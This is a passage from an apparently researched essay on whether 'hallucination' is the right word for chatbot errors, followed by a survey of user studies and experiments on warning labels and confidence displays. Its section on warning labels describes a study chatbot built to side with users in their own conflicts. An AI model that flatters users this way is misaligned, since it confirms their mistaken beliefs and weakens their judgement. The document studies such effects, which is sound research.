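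"Hallucination" did not always suggest a rare lapse, either. Tait would not call a system robust if it could completely misread a text without any sign of difficulty, and thought it would probably be better for the system to produce nothing and indicate that it had failed. Pearson found the word in a 1985 image-processing thesis by Eric Mjolsness, where it referred to all the output of one stage of a system, which made clean fingerprint patterns from random input. Pearson would like the public to think of all chatbot output as equally "hallucinated" in this sense.

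A word that applies to everything a chatbot writes can't help users identify which answers to doubt. If all of it is bullshit, or hallucinated in Mjolsness's sense, the natural remedy is a general warning or a habit of checking everything.

### Whether a chatbot is indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead listeners about the speaker's purpose, from soft bullshit, which is produced without that intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and argue more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit presupposes an "agenda", which ChatGPT lacks. On hard bullshit, they accept that people can describe a chatbot as if it had intentions, but deny that this gives it any. Routledge adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that an actor rehearsing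 a script is hardly bullshitting, despite being indifferent to whether the lines are true.

Fisher (2024) tries to keep the term without assuming that the system has a mind. Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a request for facts without having assessed whether the content is true or false. Plain next-word prediction meets this definition, but a system that checks its draft against outside sources or passes on information it has retrieved does not.

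In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a visit in the summer of 1992, with a crowd watching and Major soaked but smiling. When asked the same question a month later, it said there was no record of the incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers. The anecdote illustrates such a safeguard but doesn't show that ChatGPT had one, because other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.

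The term "bullshit" is harder to apply to models that abstain. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so it was not simply producing the most convincing answer it could. If its training penalised wrong answers, truth influenced what it learned to output, though it may not have checked whether any particular answer was true. Whether that counts as assessing the content depends on how strictly one reads Fisher's definition. A defender of the term could also reply that human bullshitters learn which claims would get them caught and avoid those claims without caring about truth.

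An answer that isn't bullshit can still be unreliable. Fisher accepts that a checked answer can be false and that its sources can be poor. Even Google's advice to eat rocks would probably not count as mindless bullshit if the system had retrieved it from the satirical article. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how good the check was, and they can't learn that from whether the answer counts as bullshit.

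### Blame

According to Marwala, the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by presenting a predictable failure as a human-like quirk of the machine. Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry that users as well as programmers could escape responsibility, for instance if a chatbot gives bad answers in health care. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" may help companies hide a weakness of their product. They note that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the term could make people think of the model as human, but used it anyway.

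The history does not support the idea that the industry invented the word for this purpose. Pearson initially suspected that it had. A Wall Street Journal columnist had traced the usage to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI, and *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, mentions an attribution to a New York Times reporter in February 2023. Tait's report predates both by more than thirty years. Pearson concludes that computer scientists coined the word several times for their own reasons, and that marketers later used it. This history is evidence against the accusation about motive but not against the prediction about blame, since companies can benefit from a word they did not invent.

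Replacing the word "hallucination" may not help much. The computer scientist Usama Fayyad, in Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, considers it more precise to say that "the model made an error", but that sentence still presents the model as the one that acts. So do "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and any sentence that calls ChatGPT a bullshitter. A company that wanted to accept responsibility could write "our chatbot gives wrong answers, and we have not been able to prevent this", whether or not it also used the word "hallucination".

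### Illness and "confabulation"

Hallucinations can be a symptom of schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. Pantsar and Fabry cite Østergaard and Nielbo, who in 2023 called the use of the word for AI a "highly stigmatizing metaphor". In the exchange of letters that AuntMinnie reports, a correspondent named Brender agreed that this use was stigmatising and should end. But hallucinations are not always a sign of illness, and bereaved people often have them. Finding out whether talk of hallucinating chatbots makes anyone think worse of patients would require evidence about public attitudes, beyond the meaning of the word.

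"Confabulation", the favourite replacement, has the same problem. It is also a clinical word, which doctors use for a symptom of dementia and of several psychiatric disorders. Marwala suggests "model confabulation" as an alternative despite dismissing "psychiatric poetry". The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted by Pantsar and Fabry, explains that in a confabulation the brain convincingly fills a gap in a person's memory, with no intention to deceive. Thornton, the other correspondent in the AuntMinnie exchange, gives the example of citing references that do not exist. The comparison partly fits, because a model that invents a birthday of the right form is also filling a gap with something plausible. This may be why NIST prefers the term.

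Pantsar and Fabry also think "confabulation" fits badly. Researchers define it in several ways, and some find it in healthy people too, including young children and participants in experiments on decision-making. In the narrower sense of false memories, it concerns events in a person's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have. The objection is fair if the term is taken literally, but Edwards had claimed only that it was a better metaphor than "hallucination", and had already conceded that it was imperfect and that ChatGPT doesn't work like a brain.

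Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports that the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan point out that "bullshit" treats the chatbot as human, just as the words it is meant to replace do. They don't object to metaphor itself, and they find both "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt. Osler is inclined to accept several metaphors, since each may draw attention to something different. That seems right for discussion among specialists, but a notice under a chat box has room for only one or two words, and most readers won't have followed the debate.

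### Plain words and "lie"

Pantsar and Fabry would drop mental metaphors and call the output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These words are familiar to everyone and don't imply anything about the machine's inner life. But they don't convey that a wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. "ChatGPT can give wrong answers that sound right" is closer to what a user needs to know than "ChatGPT can be wrong", which is true of any reference book, and it still requires no metaphor.

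Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, want a replacement for "hallucination" that covers two cases, errors and irregularities, which they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. An error is a mistake that users can make sense of, while an irregularity makes no sense to them because it violates the basic certainties on which meaningful language depends. The distinction is useful for designers because an incomprehensible answer gives users a reason for suspicion, whereas an ordinary error may give them none. Many irregularities would also fall outside any definition of hallucination that requires the output to seem plausible. However, a public notice that used the words "error" and "irregularity" would need to explain them, because they mean much the same thing in everyday use.

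Willison (2023) argues in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that warning people should come before describing the mechanism. Willison, a software developer, agrees that language models have no intentions and that treating them as human is bad. But decades of science fiction have taught people to expect a computer that knows everything and cannot lie, and new users who believe this will be misled. Willison considers this the most direct harm the systems cause, so the lesson about sentience can wait. The warning "ChatGPT will lie to you" is also short and easy to understand.

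The point about priorities is a good one, especially against "confabulation", which many people would have to look up, but it is less clear that "lie" is the best choice. Willison compares it with a deliberately long-winded paragraph that rejects "lies", "hallucinates" and "confabulates" in turn. A fairer comparison would be with "ChatGPT makes things up", which is just as short and nearly matches Willison's own words elsewhere in the article. "Lie" also implies that the speaker knows the truth. A user who takes it literally might see no motive for a chatbot to lie about train times and stop being careful, or might ask the chatbot whether it is lying and trust the reply.

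Willison also wanted to shout "Don't trust anything it says!" That was reasonable advice for factual questions in April 2023. Current models are right much more often, so a user who followed it now would reject many more correct answers. Willison does not test his assumption about whether the word "lie" makes people reject correct answers or check more.

### What experiments have tested

Researchers could test the word's effect with a simple experiment. They would show everyone the same answers, some right and some wrong, but vary one expression in the accompanying notice: "can hallucinate", "can make mistakes", "can make things up" or "can lie". They would record which answers people accepted, which they checked, and whom they blamed for the errors. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the claims that "hallucination" misleads the public, protects companies or warns people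 well are untested.

The closest experiment on wording gives the critics little support. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) randomly assigned 954 people to descriptions of fictitious AI systems with or without human-like terms. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the systems. The combination of product type and kind of human-like language seemed to matter more. However, the descriptions were of products rather than errors, and the researchers measured only the trust people reported, so "hallucination" in a warning could still have an effect.

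Other research suggests that framing can change what people believe about a system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way videos presented language models influenced which mental capacities viewers thought the models had, and a second experiment with new participants confirmed this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Petersen and Almor's finding that when an AI system caused harm, describing it as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. This finding makes the worry about blame plausible, but an agent and an instrument differ far more than "hallucination" and "error", which can both describe something the model does.

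Changing people's beliefs about a chatbot may not change their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an excessively agreeable chatbot. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three labels of increasing severity. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, less than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Those labels also had limited effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. Replacing the word "hallucination" may affect behaviour even less, because the labels differed in the information they gave as well as in tone, though flattering advice and factual errors are different problems.

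### The apology study

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing reactions to a "hallucination" and an "error". Its 162 participants read three short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot invented a research citation, which the researchers classed as a hallucination. In another, it gave the wrong time for a booking (a factual error), and in the third it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who was interested in engineering (bias). After each, participants rated whether they would be angry, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust its next answer.

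People were less willing to trust the next answer after the invented citation than after the wrong booking time (p = 0.0016). The researchers describe this as lower willingness to reuse the system, but the question was about trust. They combined the question about no longer using the chatbot with the one about anger. The three errors did not differ significantly on that scale (p = 0.08), with averages of 3.69 out of 7 for the invented citation and 3.43 for the booking error.

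None of this isolates the effect of the word "hallucination". The conversations differed in the error itself, its subject and its likely consequences. Alice had to look up the citation to discover that it did not exist, whereas the booking error had an innocent explanation, a confusion over time zones. The rating questions called each error "this mistake", so the researchers never varied the label. Under most of the published definitions, a wrong booking time stated as fact would also be a hallucination. To test the word, the researchers would have had to show everyone the same invented citation and call it a hallucination for some participants and an error for others.

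The study was mainly about how a chatbot should apologise, but it offers a little evidence about plain explanations. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that stressed the harm to Alice, and one that explained the cause. For the invented citation, the explanation was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. Critics of the word "hallucination" want the public to hear roughly this account. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they had no clear preference for the invented citation. The researchers measured only which apology people preferred and did not test whether the explanation made anyone more careful.

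The participants also showed little sign of mistaking chatbots for people. They gave an average rating of 2.39 out of 7 to statements that chatbots have minds, feelings or intentions, and 2.53 to statements that chatbots control and are responsible for what they do. When asked to explain the second rating, about 31% pointed to the humans behind the system or the people using it. Most participants already knew chatbots fairly well, so newcomers, the people Willison most wants to warn, might answer differently.

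## What users say they understand and do

More Americans know that a chatbot can be confidently wrong than know what it means for one to hallucinate. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults online in October 2025 and asked how much they agreed with a series of statements. The table combines the "slightly" and "strongly" answers, and the remaining respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

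| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "I have heard people say that AI can 'hallucinate' or make things up" | 47% | 30% |
| "I know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating" | 40% | 38% |
| "I have seen AI give me a wrong answer that sounded real" | 53% | 22% |
| "Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong" | 74% | 5% |
| "With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth" | 18% | 51% |
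| "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up" | 9% | 68% |

The 40% who said they knew the meaning did not have to explain it. The 47% may also be too high, because someone who had heard only that AI makes things up could agree with the statement. A notice reading "AI can hallucinate" would probably puzzle a large minority of Americans, which is a practical reason to prefer "AI can make things up", regardless of the philosophical objections.

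Frequent use does not seem to teach people much of the vocabulary. In April 2026, the polling company YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and only 41% of daily AI users, could identify "LLM" as "large language model".

The term is better known in some groups. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25, using mostly open questions about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 82% were familiar with hallucinations. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their respondents probably knew more about AI than the general public.

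### Why users think it happens

*New data exposes a critical literacy gap* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,021 US adults by Bospar, a public relations firm. Asked what causes an AI's factual errors, only 23% gave the answer Bospar considered right, a "predicted but incorrect sequence". Another 30% blamed a coding error and 26% blamed bad data sources. Bospar concludes that 77% failed the question, but it was a poor test because AI models drafted it, the approved answer is jargon, and bad sources do cause some errors, such as Google's advice to eat rocks.

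Open questions show more clearly what users understand. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university why language models hallucinate, and found four kinds of explanation. Some students pictured a search engine that invents an answer when its "database" has none. Others said the model predicts likely words, or that it cannot understand what it writes. A smaller group blamed unclear or incomplete prompts.

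The researchers call the database picture a misconception because it suggests that complete data would end hallucination, but it is partly right about rare facts, such as little-known people's birthdays. In practice, users may put too much faith in the remedy their explanation suggests. A student who blames the prompt may reword it and trust the next answer, and one who imagines a database may trust anything found by web search. Eom and colleagues' figures suggest that few people hold the extreme versions of these beliefs, but nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that a good prompt guarantees the truth.

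### Errors that users notice

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). In the previous 30 days, 81% had received answers they considered false or inaccurate, including 27% who said this happened "rarely" and 19% who said it happened quite or very often. In Britain, YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 17% of people who use AI to find facts have never noticed it being wrong or making things up. The figure is 11% among those who look up facts with AI every day.

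These figures reflect only the errors people noticed, so they are not error rates. If two users each receive ten wrong answers, one who checks everything might find eight, while one who checks nothing might notice two. The second user would report a more reliable chatbot even though both received the same number of wrong answers.

Among Britons who use AI for facts, 21% of those who often notice hallucinations rate their trust in chatbots at six or more out of ten, compared with 35% of those who seldom or never notice them. Noticing errors may lower trust, but people who distrust chatbots may also check answers more and so find more errors. People who use AI for facts every day notice hallucinations more often than other users but still trust chatbots much more, perhaps because they also see many good answers, or because people who trust chatbots use them more.

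Users often recognise hallucinations because the answer looks wrong. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of users said they had encountered a hallucination, and 14% did not know whether they had. Of those who had, 58% recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content, and another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These cues are least likely to reveal errors that appear plausible, which is how the researchers define hallucinations.

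The engineering students described similar methods. Just over half of their comments about detection were about signs in the answer itself, such as poor logic, too much length or missing sources. The rest described checking the answer, and 30% of those checks used the same chatbot again, for example by asking how confident it was or by repeating the question, which misses errors that the chatbot makes consistently.

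The students mostly reported invented citations, made-up facts and mistakes in their own technical subjects. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect these are the easiest errors to catch and not necessarily the most common. A student can look up a reference or run a program, but may not notice flawed reasoning in an unfamiliar subject. A company that relied only on user reports to decide where to put its warnings could therefore miss the topics where users most need help.

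### How trust changes afterwards

When Ryser and colleagues asked people how hallucinations had affected their trust in language models, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. The researchers conclude that people recalibrate their trust instead of losing it. Many of the comments fit that conclusion, but the survey caused some of the change by showing participants an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Blanchard and colleagues point out that users of AI advisors are normally trying to complete a task, not judging whether each claim is true. A questionnaire about hallucinations makes them pay more attention to errors than they would in ordinary use.

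Some respondents said their trust depended on what was at stake. One would trust an answer 100% if it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be right. These figures make more sense as willingness to act without checking than as estimates of accuracy, because a model does not become less accurate when the user has more to lose. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school. One interviewee used AI drafts for unimportant work but compared specialised answers with academic sources when accuracy mattered.

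### How often users say they check

Surveys differ widely on how many people always check AI answers. Only 1.4% of Warren and colleagues' respondents said they always verified answers, 3.9% said they never did, and 94.7% fell in between. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 15% said they always compared AI answers with another source and 9% said they never did. Among Ryser and colleagues' respondents, 38% always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% did not check.

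The question's wording probably explains part of this. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps. Someone who occasionally discusses the topic with a friend may count among the 94.7%, although that is hardly a reliable way to catch an error. The most common steps were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people online had said. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot for a confidence level were the least common.

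Respondents' reasons for checking answers were more often personal than tied to a particular risk. Of respondents, 58.5% wanted to make sure the information was accurate for their own use, 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing an answer, and 38.9% checked because the stakes were high. On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

People may check less than they report. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they always verified output, then admitted accepting AI summaries uncritically. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of a school AI workshop, students' ratings of their own skills did not predict how they managed their use of AI during a science task or how well they did. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) found in *When the source is a bot* that many participants assumed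 the chatbot was right.

"Being careful" is also probably not a single habit. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a survey about a university's chatbot and ChatGPT, measured caution with three items: deciding whether to use the chatbot based on how much accuracy matters, checking important information elsewhere, and adjusting prompts to get more reliable answers. The items had low internal consistency, meaning that people who agreed with one did not reliably agree with the others.

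### What users ask for

Self-reports are better evidence of what people want and how they understand a label, because only they can say what "85% confident" means to them. When Ryser and colleagues asked how to reduce hallucinations, 20% of respondents wanted the system to cite sources consistently, 18% suggested training or guidelines for users, and 16% wanted clear warnings. Several proposed a confidence score.

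Warren and colleagues asked respondents how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. For health advice, 79% considered it important, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and entertainment. Yet few of these respondents often asked a chatbot how confident it was. People can want this information without asking for it, because reading a label takes less effort than asking the chatbot, and they may doubt that its reply would be useful.

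The researchers had also interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 for an hour each in March 2025. They showed the participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence expressed as "high" or "low", as 85% or 30%, or in the wording of the answer. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they understood the figure in different ways, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

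The differences matter for checking. Imagine an answer with 20 separate claims and the label "85% confident".

| What the reader takes 85% to mean | What the label then implies | What is left to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong | The main point, if that risk is too high |
| The share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 claims are wrong | Every claim the reader plans to use |
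| Agreement with the source | 17 of the 20 claims match the source | The other three claims, and the source itself |
| The system has already checked the answer | The work is done | Nothing |

The first reading implies that the whole answer is probably right, and the second that it certainly contains errors the reader has to find. The third concerns whether the answer is faithful to its source, not whether it is factually correct, so the source itself needs checking. The fourth is the most dangerous because people who hold it treat a warning about possible error as a reason not to check. One interviewee told the researchers that if the chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified", so there was no need to do it again.

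Even a well-calibrated percentage can therefore mislead people if the interface does not explain it. The wording "About 85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would at least rule out the other readings, provided the company had measured that rate. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but their different readings show that a bare percentage is ambiguous.

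Most interviewees nevertheless preferred to see confidence as a percentage rather than as "high" or "low", because numbers seemed more exact. One wanted 100% confidence for a health question. Interviewees said they would find low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would destroy their trust. They were reacting to imagined situations, and in the researchers' later experiment, confidence and source indicators had only small effects on first impressions.

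Many interviewees also wanted sources, so they could see what a score was based on. They liked short excerpts that showed which passage supported a claim. But they admitted they might not open a link when in a hurry, and some had followed links to websites that did not exist.

### AI literacy and trust

Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents hoped that AI literacy, the ability to understand and judge AI systems, would help. Studies disagree about whether AI literacy raises or lowers trust. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people with lower AI literacy were usually more open to AI, because it was more likely to seem magical to them. The paper suggests that explaining AI could reduce its appeal and that seeming magical could help adoption. If so, companies have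 a commercial reason not to explain hallucination too well.

In *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026) gave 800 internet users in Israel a 26-item test. People who knew more about AI's effects on society, or scored higher on epistemic knowledge (roughly, what makes a claim worth believing), tended to trust generative AI less.

Lai and colleagues found the opposite among 934 Chinese adults. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted generative AI more, and the association was strong, at 0.69 on a standardised scale. But a third of the trust score came from statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Someone who distrusts today's chatbots could strongly agree with that statement and so score higher on trust.

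The Chinese respondents also judged their own literacy, while the Israeli ones took a test. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that had measured both self-rated and tested literacy, and found a correlation of 0.055 between them. Self-ratings would explain about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme with German-speaking adults, so the figure may differ elsewhere. Still, the Chinese result could reflect confidence with AI more than knowledge of it.

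According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), novices tend to avoid or reject AI, people with moderate literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. The claim about novices is hard to reconcile with Tully and colleagues' finding, unless inexperience and lack of knowledge have different effects. If a chatbot let self-described experts switch off its warnings, some frequent users might therefore do so despite knowing no more than anyone else about when it is wrong.

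## Experiments on warnings

To test whether a warning changes what people do, researchers choose at random who sees it. Surveys cannot show this, because people who heed warnings may differ in many other ways from people who ignore them. Researchers have run these experiments with people rating facts, diagnosing patients, solving logic puzzles and discussing their own quarrels, and the results conflict.

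### Rating answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for a general warning. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a correct one, one with subtle inventions and one with blatant ones. In their example, something is white in the correct answer, has a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and is neon green in the blatant one. Each of 419 US participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half the participants also saw a notice, adapted from ChatGPT's, that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

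| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of blatant inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtle inventions recognised as inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant inventions recognised as inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

Participants rated correct answers as highly with the warning as without it, so the warning did not simply make them suspicious of everything. Of the 12 false answers each participant saw, warned participants recognised 5.3 on average, only slightly more than the 4.4 recognised by the others. Both groups missed most of the subtle fabrications. Warned participants clicked "dislike" on more of the false answers, but they were about as likely as the others to like or share them.

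Two thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, far more than a current chatbot would give to ordinary questions. If the warning had the same effect on each false answer in a set of 100 answers with ten errors, it would help people catch less than one additional error. That would still be worthwhile if the warning really doesn't reduce belief in correct answers.

A German experiment from October 2023 seems at first to contradict this result. Its 508 participants read a conversation between a user and a fictitious chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how credible participants found the information or how trustworthy they found the chatbot. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller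 than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were far more strongly associated with perceived credibility than the disclaimer was (effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.06 on the same scale).

The German experiment could not show whether the disclaimer helps people recognise errors, because everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was true. A fall in credibility would therefore have been a drawback of the disclaimer. The result is compatible with that of Nahar and colleagues, whose warning also did not change the ratings of true answers.

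### Using advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether the standard notice affects people's decisions rather than their ratings of an answer. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three clinical cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then change their diagnosis. One group also saw a prominent notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it.

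The paper's title overstates this result. An odds ratio compares the odds of changing a diagnosis in the two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. The estimate was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% in the group without the notice, that interval corresponds to about 8% to 32% in the group with it. The trial is therefore compatible with the notice halving or doubling the use of ChatGPT's advice.

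The students also took little advice in either group. Their average "weight of advice", which is 0 for someone who ignores advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully, was 0.15, half the usual 0.30 in earlier research, so a warning could hardly reduce it further. Kıyak and colleagues had made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so changing a diagnosis was not a mistake. The trial therefore measured whether the notice made students more cautious, not whether it helped them reject bad advice. The notice may have made them think more. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

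Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with known answers, so they could measure overreliance and underreliance separately. Their 400 US participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made about half of the LSAT advice wrong. They divided the participants into four groups:

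- The control group read the plain advice.
- The disclaimer group read the same advice, followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".
- The highlighting group saw words to which the model had given a low probability in red or pink.
- The implied-answer group read the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out.

The researchers considered only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For each group, they divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. The last two columns below, which are not from the paper, show how many wrong decisions per 100 the LSAT results imply if 50% or 90% of the advice is right, assuming that people follow good and bad advice at the rates found in the study.

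| LSAT group | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio | Wrong decisions, half of advice right | Wrong decisions, 90% of advice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 45 | 36 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 37 | 31 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 43 | 47 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 40 | 42 |

Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Highlighting and the implied answer reduced the use of bad advice more than the disclaimer did, but people in those groups also followed less of the good advice. That drop could be due to chance. When advice is as poor as it was in the experiment, all three measures reduce wrong decisions. But if the system were right 90% of the time, highlighting and the implied answer would increase wrong decisions, for the same reason the warning did harm in the invented example of 100 answers.

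However, the evidence that the disclaimer works is weak. It comes from two LSAT questions, and its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three measures at once. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. In the jar task, the researchers counted people as following advice if they moved their estimate towards it, using three cut-offs: any movement, more than half of the way, and almost all of the way. With the strictest cut-off, the disclaimer reduced the use of bad advice from 32% to 21%, but the use of good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%. Highlighting reduced the use of good advice to 30%. With the loosest cut-off, the implied answer significantly reduced the use of good advice, from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some people did not want to do the arithmetic.

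Participants often misjudged how well they had done. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Only in the disclaimer group did people who had followed bad advice gain less confidence than people who had followed good advice. The disclaimer also took little extra time. People who saw highlighted text found the advice less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

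Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who read "Remember to verify this information" could only reconsider it. In real use, people might respond to the same warning by checking other sources, which could help more, or they might ignore it.

### Lowering trust

Some warnings lower people's trust in AI in general without making a particular AI-written text less persuasive. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, with 603 US adults, one group read ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Another group read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems produce biased and false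 text before the article. Everyone then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics.

The explanation lowered readers' trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no explanation. The standard notice had no significant effect on trust in AI or on the article's influence.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. The explanation was longer and mentioned that AI tools can invent such evidence. Trust fell again. The article's influence also fell, by 0.25 standard deviations, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.071). A correction after the article, which told readers that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading, reduced its influence by 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.008). The effects of the explanation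 and the correction did not differ significantly, so these results are not evidence that only the correction works. Readers who received both were statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the article.

Spearing and colleagues measured readers' agreement with opinions, such as the view that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. They did not ask whether readers believed the invented experts were real. A reader could reject an expert as fake and still find the general argument appealing.

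The experiment mentioned earlier on labels for an excessively agreeable chatbot is similar. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made it seem less objective and less trustworthy. But people remained about as sure that they had been right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

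*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* concludes that labels change what people think of a chatbot but not how much it sways them. The results, however, do not rule out a meaningful effect on influence. The strongest label reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.11 by which it reduced trust in the chatbot's performance, although only the effect on trust is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the effect on belief includes a reduction of 0.20, which is above the researchers' 0.15 threshold for a meaningful effect.

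*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If trust causes this difference, a warning that only lowers trust will help people when the chatbot is wrong and make them less accurate when it is right. The warning will therefore do harm more often when the chatbot is more accurate.

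### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what was wrong with the text, what people had to do with it and whether they could have found the error.

| Experiment | What was wrong with the text | What people had to do | Effect of the general warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Two thirds of the answers were false | Rate accuracy | Better recognition of false answers |
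| German sunscreen experiment | Nothing | Rate credibility | None significant |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Nothing clearly wrong | Keep or change a diagnosis | None detected, but very uncertain |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | About half of the advice was wrong | Keep or change an answer | Better use of advice |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Much of the advice was far too high or too low | Keep or change an estimate | No significant improvement in the ratio |
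| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | The whole article was misleading | Agree or disagree with opinions | None significant |

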